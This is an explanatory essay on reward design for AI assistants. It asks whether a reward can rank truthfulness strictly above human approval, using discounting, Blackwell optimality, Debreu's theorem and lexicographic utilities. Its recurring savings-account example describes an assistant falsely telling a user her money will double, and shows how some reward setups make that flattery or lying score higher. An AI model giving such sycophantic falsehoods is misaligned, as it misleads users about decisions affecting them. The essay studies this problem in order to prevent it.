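# Putting truthfulness strictly before approval in a reward function: discounting, scalar rewards and noisy human feedback

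## What would it mean to put truthfulness strictly before approval?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. For chat assistants such as ChatGPT, part of that reward comes from people who compare the assistant's replies. They judge a reply partly on whether it is true and partly on whether they like it, and these can conflict. A designer might want truth to take priority whenever they do, so that no amount of approval could make up for a loss of truthfulness. Whether a reward can express that preference depends on exactly what the designer wants, how rewards add up over time, and how well the people comparing replies can tell what is true.

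Suppose a user tells an assistant that she has put 10,000 dollars into an account paying 4 per cent a year and expects the money to double in ten years. She will actually have about 14,800 dollars, because ten years at 4 per cent multiplies a balance by about 1.48. The assistant can tell her this unwelcome fact, or it can flatter her by congratulating her and falsely saying that her plan will double her savings.

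Each reply gets two scores. The truthfulness score, T, is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If nobody can be sure, T is the probability that the statement is true. The approval score, A, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a rater or user likes the reply. The accurate reply has T = 1 and A = 0.3, and the flattering reply has T = 0 and A = 0.9.

### From raters' choices to a reward

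A policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do: for every situation, a probability for each possible action. In a conversation the situation is everything written so far and the action is the assistant's next reply, and each reply counts as one step. Every step brings a reward r, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

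The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. If γ is below 1, the weights of infinitely many steps add up to a finite number, 1/(1−γ), called the effective horizon.

Suppose approval is the only reward, γ is 0.9, and the user asks three questions like the one about her savings. Flattering her three times earns 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.44. Three accurate replies earn 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243, or about 0.81. Training on this reward pushes the policy towards flattery at every step.

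Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, so developers estimate one from people's comparisons of replies. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between replies to the same prompt and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives any reply a single score. Finally, they have the language model generate replies, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to produce replies that score higher.

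The link between comparisons and scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives two replies y₁ and y₂ the scores r(y₁) and r(y₂), the probability that a rater prefers y₁ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

Only the difference between the scores matters, and equal scores give each reply an even chance of winning. If the scores equalled the approval scores in the savings example, the difference would be 0.6 and the formula would give the flattering reply about a 65 per cent chance of winning. In practice, developers start from the raters' choices and adjust the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. If the flattering reply wins 80 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting difference is ln 4, about 1.39, in its favour. The scores contain no information about truth beyond what the raters noticed and cared about.

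Lambert points out that an episode is normally one prompt and one reply, and that implementations usually set the discount factor γ to 1, so discounting has no effect. It starts to matter when developers train on whole conversations or long tasks. Developers also subtract a penalty from the reward as the model drifts from the language model they started with, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in and optimising very hard against it produces bad results.

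The other difficulty is that so many things go into that one score. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, which accompanies the book, lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's own psychology and culture. T and A don't appear in the score as separate quantities, so any priority of one over the other has to survive being combined with everything else into a single number.

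### What the two scores measure

Truthfulness differs from honesty. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as truthful if it states only what is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of lying in language models, measures honesty by comparing what a model states with what it believes, and separately measures accuracy by comparing what it believes with the facts.

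An assistant that miscalculates compound interest and sincerely reports that the money will double is honest but untruthful. If it calculates the correct factor of 1.48 and still reports a doubling, it is also dishonest. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides failures of truthfulness into these two kinds, capability failures and dishonesty. Both get T = 0, so a reward for T treats them alike, even though only the dishonest assistant had calculated the correct answer.

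Evans and colleagues give two reasons relevant to training for scoring truth rather than honesty. First, checking a statement against the world doesn't require finding out what a machine believes, which may not even be a well-defined question. Second, if a system is rewarded for saying only what it believes, but false statements also earn reward, it can get both rewards by coming to believe the falsehoods.

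T also has gaps. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a question-answering test that scores statements from 0 to 1 as described above, counts "No comment" as truthful. Under the narrow definition in *Truthful AI*, a system that never states anything is perfectly truthful. That definition also does not cover true statements that mislead.

These gaps are worse under a strict priority than they look, because approval decides every tie. Suppose the assistant could also reply, "Your balance will grow every single year." That is true and cheerful but beside the point. It scores T = 1 and, say, A = 0.7, so it ties with the accurate reply on truthfulness and beats it on approval. The priority is satisfied, but the user still thinks her money will double. A designer who wants the priority to protect her therefore needs either a stricter T that marks down misleading omissions or a separate score for how informative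 a reply is, such as the one *TruthfulQA* adds.

Approval differs from benefit. A measures how much somebody likes a reply on reading it, while the benefit depends on what happens ten years later, when the user is either 5,200 dollars short of what she had planned on or has long since changed the plan. Developers optimise liking because they can collect data on it. In Lambert's terms, it is a proxy objective, something measurable that stands in for what they care about. A designer can therefore rank truth above approval and still think the user's welfare matters more than either. Ranking truth above the user's welfare would be a much more contentious position.

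Putting truthfulness before approval is meant to prevent sycophancy, which is telling people what pleases them, or agreeing with what they already think, at the expense of accuracy. The flattering reply is a clear example. A reward based on approval alone will encourage sycophancy wherever raters prefer a pleasing falsehood, and how often they do has to be measured by experiment.

### Lexical priority

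The term for a strict ranking of this kind comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) proposes handling conflicts between principles of justice by putting some of them in a "serial or lexical order". He concedes that the correct word is "lexicographical", but found it too cumbersome. Dictionaries order words this way. "Azure" comes before "baby" because *a* comes before *b*, whatever letters follow, and the second letters matter only when the first letters tie. Rawls wanted equal liberty to have the same kind of priority over the principle that regulates economic inequality.

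Reply X ranks above reply Y if T(X) is greater than T(Y), or if T(X) equals T(Y) and A(X) is greater than A(Y). This rule is severe because even the smallest difference in truthfulness outweighs any difference in approval. *On the Lexical Ordering of Social States* (1992) points out the same severity in Rawls's second principle, which suggests that no gain to the better-off, however large, can justify even a minute loss to the least prosperous.

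The obvious alternative is a weighted sum, wT + A, where w is the weight on truthfulness. The accurate reply scores w + 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9, so the accurate reply scores higher whenever w exceeds 0.6. With w = 1 the weighted sum and the lexical rule agree, so an observer who saw only this choice could not tell which rule produced it.

The lexical rule and the weighted sum can disagree when the gap in truthfulness is narrow. Suppose one forecast of next year's interest rate has truthfulness T = 0.90 and approval A = 0.3, and another has T = 0.89 and A = 0.9. The lexical rule selects the first. The weighted sum with w = 1 scores them 1.20 and 1.79 and selects the second, and w would have to exceed 60 to reverse that choice. Rawls represents weighted trade-offs with indifference curves, which join equally good combinations, so that along a curve more of one thing makes up for less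 of another. A lexical order has no such curves, because no two different pairs of T and A are equally good.

Rawls conceded that a lexical order "appears to offend our sense of moderation and good judgment". He doubted that one could ever be strictly correct in general, but hoped it could be an illuminating approximation under special conditions. He also thought it made sense only if the earlier principle set a definite requirement that people could meet, since otherwise the later principles would never come into play. He supposed that equal liberty could meet this condition. If the principle of maximising total satisfaction came first, the later principles would never come into play, because there is always a little more satisfaction to be had.

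How much approval matters under the strict rule depends on how truthfulness is measured. If T is simply 0 or 1, many replies reach 1, and the choice among them depends on approval, which can favor gentler wording or a clearer explanation. If T is a probability, exact ties are rare, so approval hardly ever affects the choice. The assistant would then give up any amount of clarity or kindness to raise the probability of being right by a thousandth. It is easy to agree to "truth first" with the mild binary version in mind and then write down the extreme probabilistic one.

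### Statements, totals or labels

The answers also depend on whether the designer imposes the priority on each statement, on the expected total over time, or on the labels that raters give.

If truthfulness comes strictly before approval for each statement, the rule works like the definition in *Truthful AI*, which covers every statement S without exception. At each step, the assistant keeps only the truest available replies and chooses among them by approval. No later gain, even in truthfulness, justifies a false statement now.

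The priority permits such exchanges if it applies to the expected total. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) define it this way in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which develops training methods for several rewards ranked by importance. They first select the policies with the highest expected discounted sum of the top-ranked reward, then select from these the ones with the highest expected discounted sum of the next. They distinguish this from maximising one reward subject to a constraint on another. One practical difference is that the lexicographic approach doesn't require the designer to know beforehand what level of the top-ranked reward is attainable.

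Suppose the user with the savings account is touchy. If the assistant answers accurately, she closes the conversation. If it flatters her, she stays and asks more questions, all of which it answers truthfully. With γ = 0.9, the accurate reply yields a truthfulness total of 1. The flattering reply yields 0 now, 0.9 for the next answer and 0.81 for the one after. The accurate reply has the higher total if she would ask one more question (1 against 0.9), but the flattering reply has the higher total if she would ask two (1.71 against 1). In the second case, a strict priority on the total requires the assistant to lie, even though approval has not entered the calculation.

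Part of this result depends on where the reward scale puts zero. If a true statement earns 0 and a false one earns −1, the accurate policy totals 0 and the flattering policy −1, however long she stays. Subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change how the policies rank when all conversations have the same length. Here the length depends on the reply, so the constant can change the ranking.

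If the priority is imposed on the labels, it becomes an instruction to the raters. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, in 2022, and Lambert describes pages of guidance on ranking replies as helpful, truthful and harmless. A lexical version would tell raters to choose the truer reply, and to go by which they like more only when two replies are equally true. The assistant is trained on scores from a reward model fitted to the raters' choices, not on the instruction itself. If raters pick the accurate reply over the flattering one in 95 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is ln 19, about 2.94. This difference is large but finite, and it enters the return like any other quantity. Raters can also follow the instruction and still get the label wrong. A rater who believes that money doubles in ten years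 at 4 per cent will mark the flattering reply as the truer one.

In the simplest kind of training, each episode has one prompt and one reply, so the total has only one term and the statement version and the total version are the same. This requires that the policy can choose its reply to each prompt independently. A real network shares its parameters across all prompts, so making it more accurate about savings accounts may make it less accurate about something else. Under the total version, that change counts as an improvement whenever it raises the sum across prompts.

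## How does a discounted sum represent value over a long horizon?

In a conversation or a long task, the discount factor γ determines how much a reward counts depending on when it arrives. A reward t steps away has weight γᵗ, so each further step of delay multiplies its weight by γ.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight after 100 steps | Weight after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
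| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | infinite | none | 1 | 1 |

The half-life, ln 0.5 / ln γ, is the delay that halves a reward's weight. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. For γ below 1, the share of the total weight that lies n or more steps away is γⁿ, so with γ = 0.99, about 37 per cent of the weight lies beyond the effective horizon of 100 steps.

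Small changes in the discount factor γ have large effects on value when γ is near 1. Pitis (2019) points out in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant stream of reward by more than 10 per cent. The effect of γ also depends on the size of a step. If each step is a single token (a word or part of a word) rather than a whole reply, a γ of 0.99 compounds to about 0.13 over a 200-token reply.

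Geometric weights also keep a plan stable as time passes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a person who prefers 110 dollars in 101 days to 100 dollars in 100 days, but takes the 100 dollars when day 100 comes. Weights of the form 1/(1+t), a kind of hyperbolic discounting with t as the delay in days, produce this reversal, since 110/102 is more than 100/101 but 110/2 is less than 100. With a daily γ of 0.9, she would choose the 100 dollars both in advance and on day 100, since 110 × 0.9 is 99, and with a γ of 0.95 she would choose the 110 dollars both times, since 110 × 0.95 is 104.5.

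### A case where γ reverses the ranking

Suppose approval is the only reward, and the user with the savings account keeps asking similar questions forever. She rates each accurate reply 0.3 and each flattering one 0.9 until she has received ten false replies. Then she catches on and rates every reply 0.2. In the long run, an assistant that is always accurate averages 0.3 per reply, and one that always flatters averages 0.2.

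With γ = 0.9, the accurate policy's return is 3.0 and the flattering policy's is 6.6. With γ = 0.99 the order changes, to 30.0 against 26.7. The first ten replies carry a share 1 − γ¹⁰ of the total weight and the rest carry γ¹⁰, so the two policies tie when

0.9(1 − γ¹⁰) + 0.2γ¹⁰ = 0.3

The solution is γ ≈ 0.985, which gives an effective horizon of about 65 replies. For any smaller γ, the return is higher for the policy that does worse in the long run. The horizon has to be much longer than ten replies because flattery gains 0.6 per reply at the start and loses only 0.1 per reply afterwards.

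*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives a smaller example, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 after five steps. The delayed reward is favoured only when γ is high enough. They conclude that γ changes the problem that common learning algorithms solve, so it is more than a technical setting.

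### Why discount at all?

Discounting keeps the sum finite, which is the usual mathematical reason for using it. Without discounting, a reward of 0.3 per reply adds up to infinity in a conversation that never ends, and so does 0.2. But tasks that end have finite totals anyway, and in tasks that don't end the average reward per step is finite. Bowling and colleagues also give a way to compare infinite totals directly, which ranks one policy at least as high as another if its running total is at least as large from some step onwards. After n replies, for n of 10 or more, the flattering policy has collected 7 + 0.2n and the accurate one 0.3n, so the accurate policy stays ahead from the 71st reply onwards. The need for a finite sum also doesn't determine whether to use a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.999, since both give one.

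A better reason is that the task might stop at random. If every step has a chance 1 − γ of ending the task, the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted return. A γ of 0.99 describes conversations that last 100 replies on average. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) set out this identity in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. They warn that this approach can be inaccurate when the chance of ending depends on the state or the action, as it does for the touchy user who leaves after an accurate reply and stays after a flattering one. A model of her needs a separate chance of ending for each kind of reply.

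Economists justify discounting by time preference. A dollar today can earn interest, so it is worth more than a dollar next year. At 4 per cent, the yearly discount factor is 1/1.04, about 0.96, and 14,800 dollars in ten years is worth 10,000 now. It would be hard to justify the discount factors in the table this way, because if replies come a minute apart, 4 per cent a year implies an effective horizon of about 13 million replies. It is also not obvious why an accurate answer tomorrow should be worth less than one today. The discounted sum also describes people's behaviour poorly. Pitis cites a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, who found that it "has little empirical support". He doesn't think this refutes it as a standard of rationality, because people often fall short of such standards.

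Finally, discounting makes learning easier. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, note that in some applications γ serves only to reduce the variance of the estimates that guide training, or to make the algorithm converge. To judge one reply, an algorithm looks at the rewards that follow it, and much of the variation in those rewards has nothing to do with that reply. If every step adds independent noise with variance σ², the return has noise with variance σ²/(1 − γ²), which is about 5σ² at γ = 0.9, 50σ² at 0.99 and 500σ² at 0.999. Choosing γ to reduce this noise helps the algorithm learn, but it doesn't reflect what the designer wants. In the savings example, γ = 0.9 would make the estimates less noisy, but they would lead the algorithm to prefer constant flattery to constant accuracy.

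Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish problems with an inherent discount, where γ represents a preference for earlier rewards or the chance that the process ends at random, from problems where the discount is artificial. When the discount is artificial, a low γ may still be the best choice for training, but a designer should count any change it causes in the ranking of policies as an error.

### What a fixed γ assumes about preferences

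Another way to test discounting is to start from a designer's preferences and ask when a discounted sum can represent them. Bowling and colleagues do this for preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The outcomes here are whole histories of what the system observed and did. They begin with four standard axioms from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

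- Completeness: the designer can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: the comparisons don't run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: some mixture of the best and worst of three lotteries is exactly as good as the middle one.

These axioms guarantee a utility u for every history, but they don't guarantee that u is a sum of rewards for single steps. For that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be one exchange between user and assistant, let A and B be two possible continuations, and let t·A mean the exchange followed by A. The axiom is

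[1/(1+γ)] (t·A) + [γ/(1+γ)] B ~ [1/(1+γ)] (t·B) + [γ/(1+γ)] A

where ~ means "exactly as good as" and the fractions are probabilities. In terms of utility, this comes to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ [u(A) − u(B)]

If future A is better than future B by 1 unit, putting the same exchange in front of both leaves A better by γ units. Suppose a coin toss will pick one of the two futures, and the designer has to put an extra exchange in front of one of them before the toss. With γ = 1, she must not care which one she delays, even if one future is far better than the other. With γ = 0.9, she would rather delay the worse future.

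Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are rewards r and discounts γ such that u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every exchange t and later history h. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates this theorem as a condition on preferences over policies.

In that theorem, the discount can differ from one exchange to another. A fixed γ needs the stronger assumption that every exchange shrinks later differences by the same factor. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the axiom with a single γ and derives a fixed discount for both scalar and vector rewards.

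Some reasonable preferences break this assumption. A designer might hold that later replies matter less once the user knows that her savings won't double, because she can now protect herself. The discount factor would then be lower after the accurate reply than after the flattering one. Other preferences don't fit even a varying discount factor. Suppose the designer wants the second reply to use the same currency as the first. The first reply then determines whether dollars or euros are better in the second, but changing the discount factor only multiplies the difference in value between them by a positive number, which can't reverse the preference. Bowling and colleagues trace a similar counterexample to a violation of the fifth axiom, and note that adding the relevant history to the state can resolve it.

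Pitis describes someone who walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The low path has utility 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50, and the walker can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that include jumps. None of these utilities looks irrational, but no three-state model with a fixed discount factor γ reproduces them all. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the four routes with jumps give the low path −30 and the middle path −20, which wrongly ranks the low path below the middle one.

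From seven axioms, Pitis derives a discount that depends on the state and action. It can exceed 1 at some steps, provided that there is discounting in the long run, whereas Bowling and colleagues keep it between 0 and 1. Pitis also partly justifies a fixed γ by proving that, for any γ below 1, there is a reward function that gives the best policy its correct value and keeps it the best. However, the same reward function can rank the other policies wrongly, which matters because training rarely finds the best policy exactly. Constructing this reward function also requires already knowing the best policy's utilities.

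### Long-run averages and Blackwell optimality

If the aim does not include a discount, a natural alternative is to maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited run. However, this criterion ignores everything that happens in any finite period. In the savings example, suppose a third policy flatters the user nine times and is accurate from then on. She never receives a tenth false reply, so she goes on rating accurate replies 0.3. The average criterion treats this policy and the always accurate one as equal.

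To separate them requires a second quantity, the bias, which is the total by which a policy's rewards exceed its long-run average. Flattering nine times gives a bias of 9 × 0.6, or 5.4. Dewanto and Gallagher present an expansion, which goes back to David Blackwell's work in 1962, that connects both quantities to the discounted return:

return = average/(1 − γ) + bias + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1

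| Policy | Average | Bias | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 0.99 | Return, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accurate | 0.3 | 0 | 3.0 | 30.0 | 300.0 |
| Always flattering | 0.2 | 7 | 6.6 | 26.7 | 207.0 |
| Flattering nine times, then accurate | 0.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 35.2 | 305.4 |

As γ approaches 1, the factor 1/(1 − γ) that multiplies the average reward grows without limit, while the bias stays fixed. Any advantage in the average, however small, eventually outweighs any advantage in bias, so bias decides only between policies with equal averages. A single reward therefore produces a lexicographic order, but this order ranks the long run above the short run, not one aim above another. It also holds only in the limit, because the average has a finite weight at any fixed γ below 1.

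If two policies tie on both average and bias, later terms of the expansion determine their order. A policy that is best at every level is Blackwell optimal, meaning it has the highest discounted return from every state for all γ sufficiently close to 1. Blackwell proved that such a policy exists whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a proof that starts from the fact that a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' returns is therefore either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many policies to compare, there is a largest γ at which any two of them change places, and the ranking stays fixed above it. For the three policies in the table, that value is 0.985.

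A designer who knew the critical value could then choose a γ above it, but in the worst case that value is extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites results for problems with n states and random transitions in which the required effective horizon is of the order of 2^(n/3), so three more states can double it. A much shorter effective horizon can be enough if only the long-run average has to be right. For deterministic problems whose rewards are whole numbers no larger than W, 8Wn³ is enough.

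Long horizons also take more computing time. Allamigeon and colleagues note that the number of iterations in one standard method grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), and that the complexity of some methods that learn from experience grows with the cube of that quantity. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the first bound by about ten and the second by about a thousand. Naik and colleagues add that most algorithms for learning discounted values become less stable as γ rises, and that the critical value of γ depends on facts about the environment that the designer usually doesn't know.

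They have another reason to prefer maximising the average reward directly. In a task without end, a policy is usually called optimal if it has the highest discounted return from every state. A network too small to represent every policy may have to do worse in one state to do better in another, so there may be no optimal policy. The average reward gives each policy one number, so policies can always be compared. I see no such difficulty in tasks with a definite start, such as prompts drawn from a dataset, because the expected return from the start is already one number.

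The average has its own technical problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe how a tiny change in a policy can change its average drastically. An assistant that flatters the savings user once in a million replies will eventually give ten false replies, and its average will fall to 0.2, while the average of an assistant that never flatters stays at 0.3. Training methods that improve a policy by small adjustments can struggle with such jumps.

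### Discount factors in use

Training on single replies usually involves no discount, as Lambert noted. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, treat each token as a step and describe the common setup where only the last token earns a reward. With γ = 1, the return at every token equals the score of the whole reply. With γ = 0.99, the return at the first token would be 0.37 times the score for a 100-token reply and 0.14 times the score for a 200-token one, so training would favor shorter replies whether or not the raters preferred them.

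Values of γ close to 1 are common in control problems and games, where a system acts over many steps. Grand-Clément and Petrik consider such values reasonable in finance, healthcare and game playing. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes how developers push γ towards 1 in tasks without end to approximate a Blackwell-optimal policy, at the risk of slow and unstable learning. Varying discounts have also moved from theory into algorithms such as *AdaGamma* (2026), where the discount depends on the state.

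An assistant that works through many turns falls between these cases. Its task usually ends, so γ = 1 gives a finite return, but noise builds up over the turns, which is a reason to discount. The choice of γ matters a lot when the reward comes only at the end. In a 50-turn task, the final reward discounted back to the first turn keeps 61 per cent of its value with γ = 0.99 per turn, and 0.6 per cent with γ = 0.9.

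## Can a single number represent a strict priority?

A strict priority ranks outcomes by truthfulness T and uses approval A only to break ties, but a return is a single number whatever the discount factor. The designer must therefore combine both scores into one number so that approval never outweighs truthfulness. Whether this is possible depends on how many values T can take and on whether she has to rank gambles as well as certain outcomes.

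### Certain outcomes

Suppose every reply has a known T and a known A, and T can be any number from 0 to 1. The designer wants a function u(T, A) that gives the higher number to whichever of two replies ranks higher. In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu proved that no such function exists. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, presents the proof in a few lines. In terms of T and A, it goes like this:

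1. Pick any level of truthfulness t, and imagine two replies at that level, one with A = 0.3 and one with A = 0.9. The better-liked reply ranks higher, so u(t, 0.9) is greater than u(t, 0.3). The stretch of the number line between these two values is t's gap.
2. Pick a slightly higher level, s. Even the less-liked reply at s outranks the better-liked reply at t, so u(s, 0.3) is greater than u(t, 0.9). The gap for s therefore lies wholly above the gap for t, and no two gaps overlap.
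3. Between any two different numbers there is a fraction of whole numbers. Choose one fraction from each gap. Since the gaps don't overlap, these fractions are all different.
4. Every t between 0 and 1 now has a fraction of its own. But fractions can be put in a list (1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on), and the numbers between 0 and 1 cannot. There are too few fractions to go round, so u cannot exist.

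The proof assumes nothing about the form of u, so replacing a weighted sum with a more complex formula doesn't help. The proof also uses only two values of A, so the problem comes from how finely T varies.

A single number can represent the strict priority if T takes finitely many values and A is bounded. Suppose A lies between 0 and 1. When T is 0 or 1, 2T + A works, because false replies score between 0 and 1 and true ones between 2 and 3. When T comes in steps of 0.01, 101T + A works, because each step of T adds 1.01 and two approval scores never differ by more than 1. If A had no upper limit, a false reply with enough approval would outscore a true one under either formula. The designer could prevent that by first replacing A with A/(1 + A), which keeps approval scores in the same order and stays below 1.

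Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, showed that a lexicographic order has a utility function if and only if every attribute except the last has countably many levels, meaning the levels can be put in a list. T could therefore be any fraction between 0 and 1, and A any number. Their construction lists the values of T, gives each one an interval on the number line, with lengths that add up to less than 1, and compresses the whole range of A into each interval. A weighted sum can't represent the order when T can be any fraction, because for any weight w there are two fractions so close together that a difference in A outweighs w times the difference in T.

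Some developers already rely on the bounded case. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes the training of search agents, AI systems that answer questions by looking things up. The reward is the answer's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well it matches the correct answer, plus a bonus of at most 0.25 for progress in retrieving information. An answer with an F1 of 1 therefore always outranks one with an F1 of 0, but the bonus can reverse the order of partly correct answers. For example, an answer with an F1 of 0.5 and the full bonus gets 0.75, which beats one with an F1 of 0.6 and no bonus. Before settling on 0.25, the researchers checked several bonus sizes for such reversals, using 2,617 pairs of saved attempts with unequal F1.

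### Uncertain outcomes

Debreu's argument applies to policies just as it did to replies, even if each statement is scored 0 or 1. Training compares policies, and a policy assigns probabilities to replies. If the assistant flatters the savings user with probability p and otherwise tells the truth, its expected truthfulness is 1 − p, which can be any number from 0 to 1. When it tells the truth, it could give the accurate reply (T = 1, A = 0.3) or cheerfully remark that her balance will grow every year (T = 1, A = 0.7). Policies with the same expected truthfulness can therefore differ in expected approval.

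A strict priority conflicts with continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms from the previous section (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity). Suppose the designer ranks lottery p at least as high as lottery q, and q at least as high as lottery r. Continuity requires that, for some probability α, q is exactly as good as αp + (1−α)r, the lottery that leads to p with probability α and to r otherwise.

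The designer's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a utility such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique except for their zero point and unit.

A strict priority of expected T over expected A satisfies the first three axioms. It satisfies independence because mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one shrinks their differences in expected T and expected A by the same factor, without changing the sign of either difference.

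Continuity fails because the cheerful remark ranks above the accurate reply, which ranks above the flattering one (T = 0, A = 0.9), yet no mixture of the cheerful remark and the flattering reply ties with the accurate reply. Let α be the probability of the cheerful remark. If α is exactly 1, the mixture is just the cheerful remark and ranks above the accurate reply. If α is 0.999999, expected truthfulness is 0.999999, which is less than 1, so the mixture ranks below the accurate reply. Even if the accurate reply were as blunt as possible, with A = 0, any chance of a falsehood would still rank the mixture below it.

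With a weighted sum wT + A there is always a tie. The cheerful remark scores w + 0.7, the accurate reply w + 0.3 and the flattering reply 0.9, so the mixture equals the accurate reply when the chance of flattery is

0.4 / (w − 0.2)

In return for 0.4 more approval, the designer accepts a 50 per cent risk of a falsehood with w = 1, about 0.4 per cent with w = 100, and about 0.004 per cent with w = 10,000. Raising the weight lowers this risk, but no finite weight lowers it to zero.

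Economists have several versions of the continuity axiom, some weaker than others. The Archimedean version requires only that some genuine mixture of the best and worst outcomes is better than the middle one and that some other mixture is worse. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) shows that any one of three versions, including the Archimedean one, guarantees expected utility with a single number when combined with the other three axioms. A strict priority satisfies those other axioms but has no such utility, so it must violate all three versions. Fitting a strict priority into a single number would therefore take more than replacing one of these versions with another.

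It is not obvious that a designer should care about violating continuity. Preferences that violate transitivity can form a cycle, but preferences that violate only continuity still form a consistent ranking, with a jump in it. The usual argument for continuity is that people accept tiny risks of terrible outcomes for modest gains, as when they risk a fatal crash by driving across town to save ten dollars. A designer could accept this evidence about how people weigh death against money and still refuse to weigh truth against approval.

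### Replacing the number with a vector

In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner published a theorem that does not require continuity. If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, the designer can still rank lotteries by expected utility, but each utility is a vector, a list of numbers, and she compares the lists lexicographically. If continuity also holds, one number is enough. In the savings example, the utility of a reply is (T, A). An even chance of the accurate or the flattering reply has expected utility (0.5, 0.6), which ranks below the accurate reply's (1, 0.3).

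Lists of numbers also work when outcomes are certain. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that lexicographically ordered vectors can represent any transitive ordering of alternatives, whatever the alternatives are. The lists may have to be long. Shakerinava and colleagues state Hausner's theorem with a finite number of components, whereas *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* treats finite lists as a special case. Two components are enough for truthfulness and approval.

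Hausner's vectors can be changed in more ways than ordinary utilities without changing the preferences they represent. The designer can rescale T and A separately, and can add any multiple of T to the approval component, so (T, A + 5T) represents the same preferences as (T, A). Approval matters only between lotteries with equal expected T, and the extra term has the same expected value for both. Adding even a thousandth of A to the truthfulness component would change the ranking, because approval could then decide between lotteries that differ slightly in truthfulness. A strict priority has no exchange rate between approval and truthfulness.

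Hausner's theorem covers final outcomes. Shakerinava and colleagues extend it to decisions made one step at a time by adding an axiom called Memorylessness. Putting the same event in front of two possible futures must either preserve the designer's preference between them or make all futures equally good, in which case the event is terminal. The utility of an event e followed by a history h is then

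u(e·h) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(h)

This has the form of an ordinary return, except that the reward r(e) is a vector and the discount Γ(e) is a matrix. With two components, the matrix contains a discount for truthfulness, a discount for approval, and a number that sets how much later truthfulness affects the approval component. The fourth entry, which would let later approval affect the truthfulness component, must be zero to preserve the priority.

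Without the temporal γ-indifference axiom from the previous section, the two discounts could differ, and a designer could look far ahead for truth and only a short way for approval. The axiom requires one γ for both. With γ = 0.9, three accurate replies give a vector return of (2.71, 0.81), and three flattering ones give (0, 2.44). Flattering the user only on her third question gives (1.90, 1.30), which ranks above constant flattery and below constant accuracy. The truth totals alone determine this ranking.

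Shakerinava and colleagues call a problem with rewards of this kind a lexicographic Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning. In it, an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next.

### Falsehood as an infinitely bad event

Hausner's theorem does not determine how many components the vector needs. Shakerinava and colleagues give a simple condition, Safety First, under which it needs two. One outcome is assumed to be infinitely bad, so any lottery with a positive chance of it ranks below every lottery that is certain to avoid it. Continuity still holds among safe outcomes. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* contains a theorem with a similar structure, in which preferences are continuous within one set of options, and those options are incommensurable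 with any outside it.

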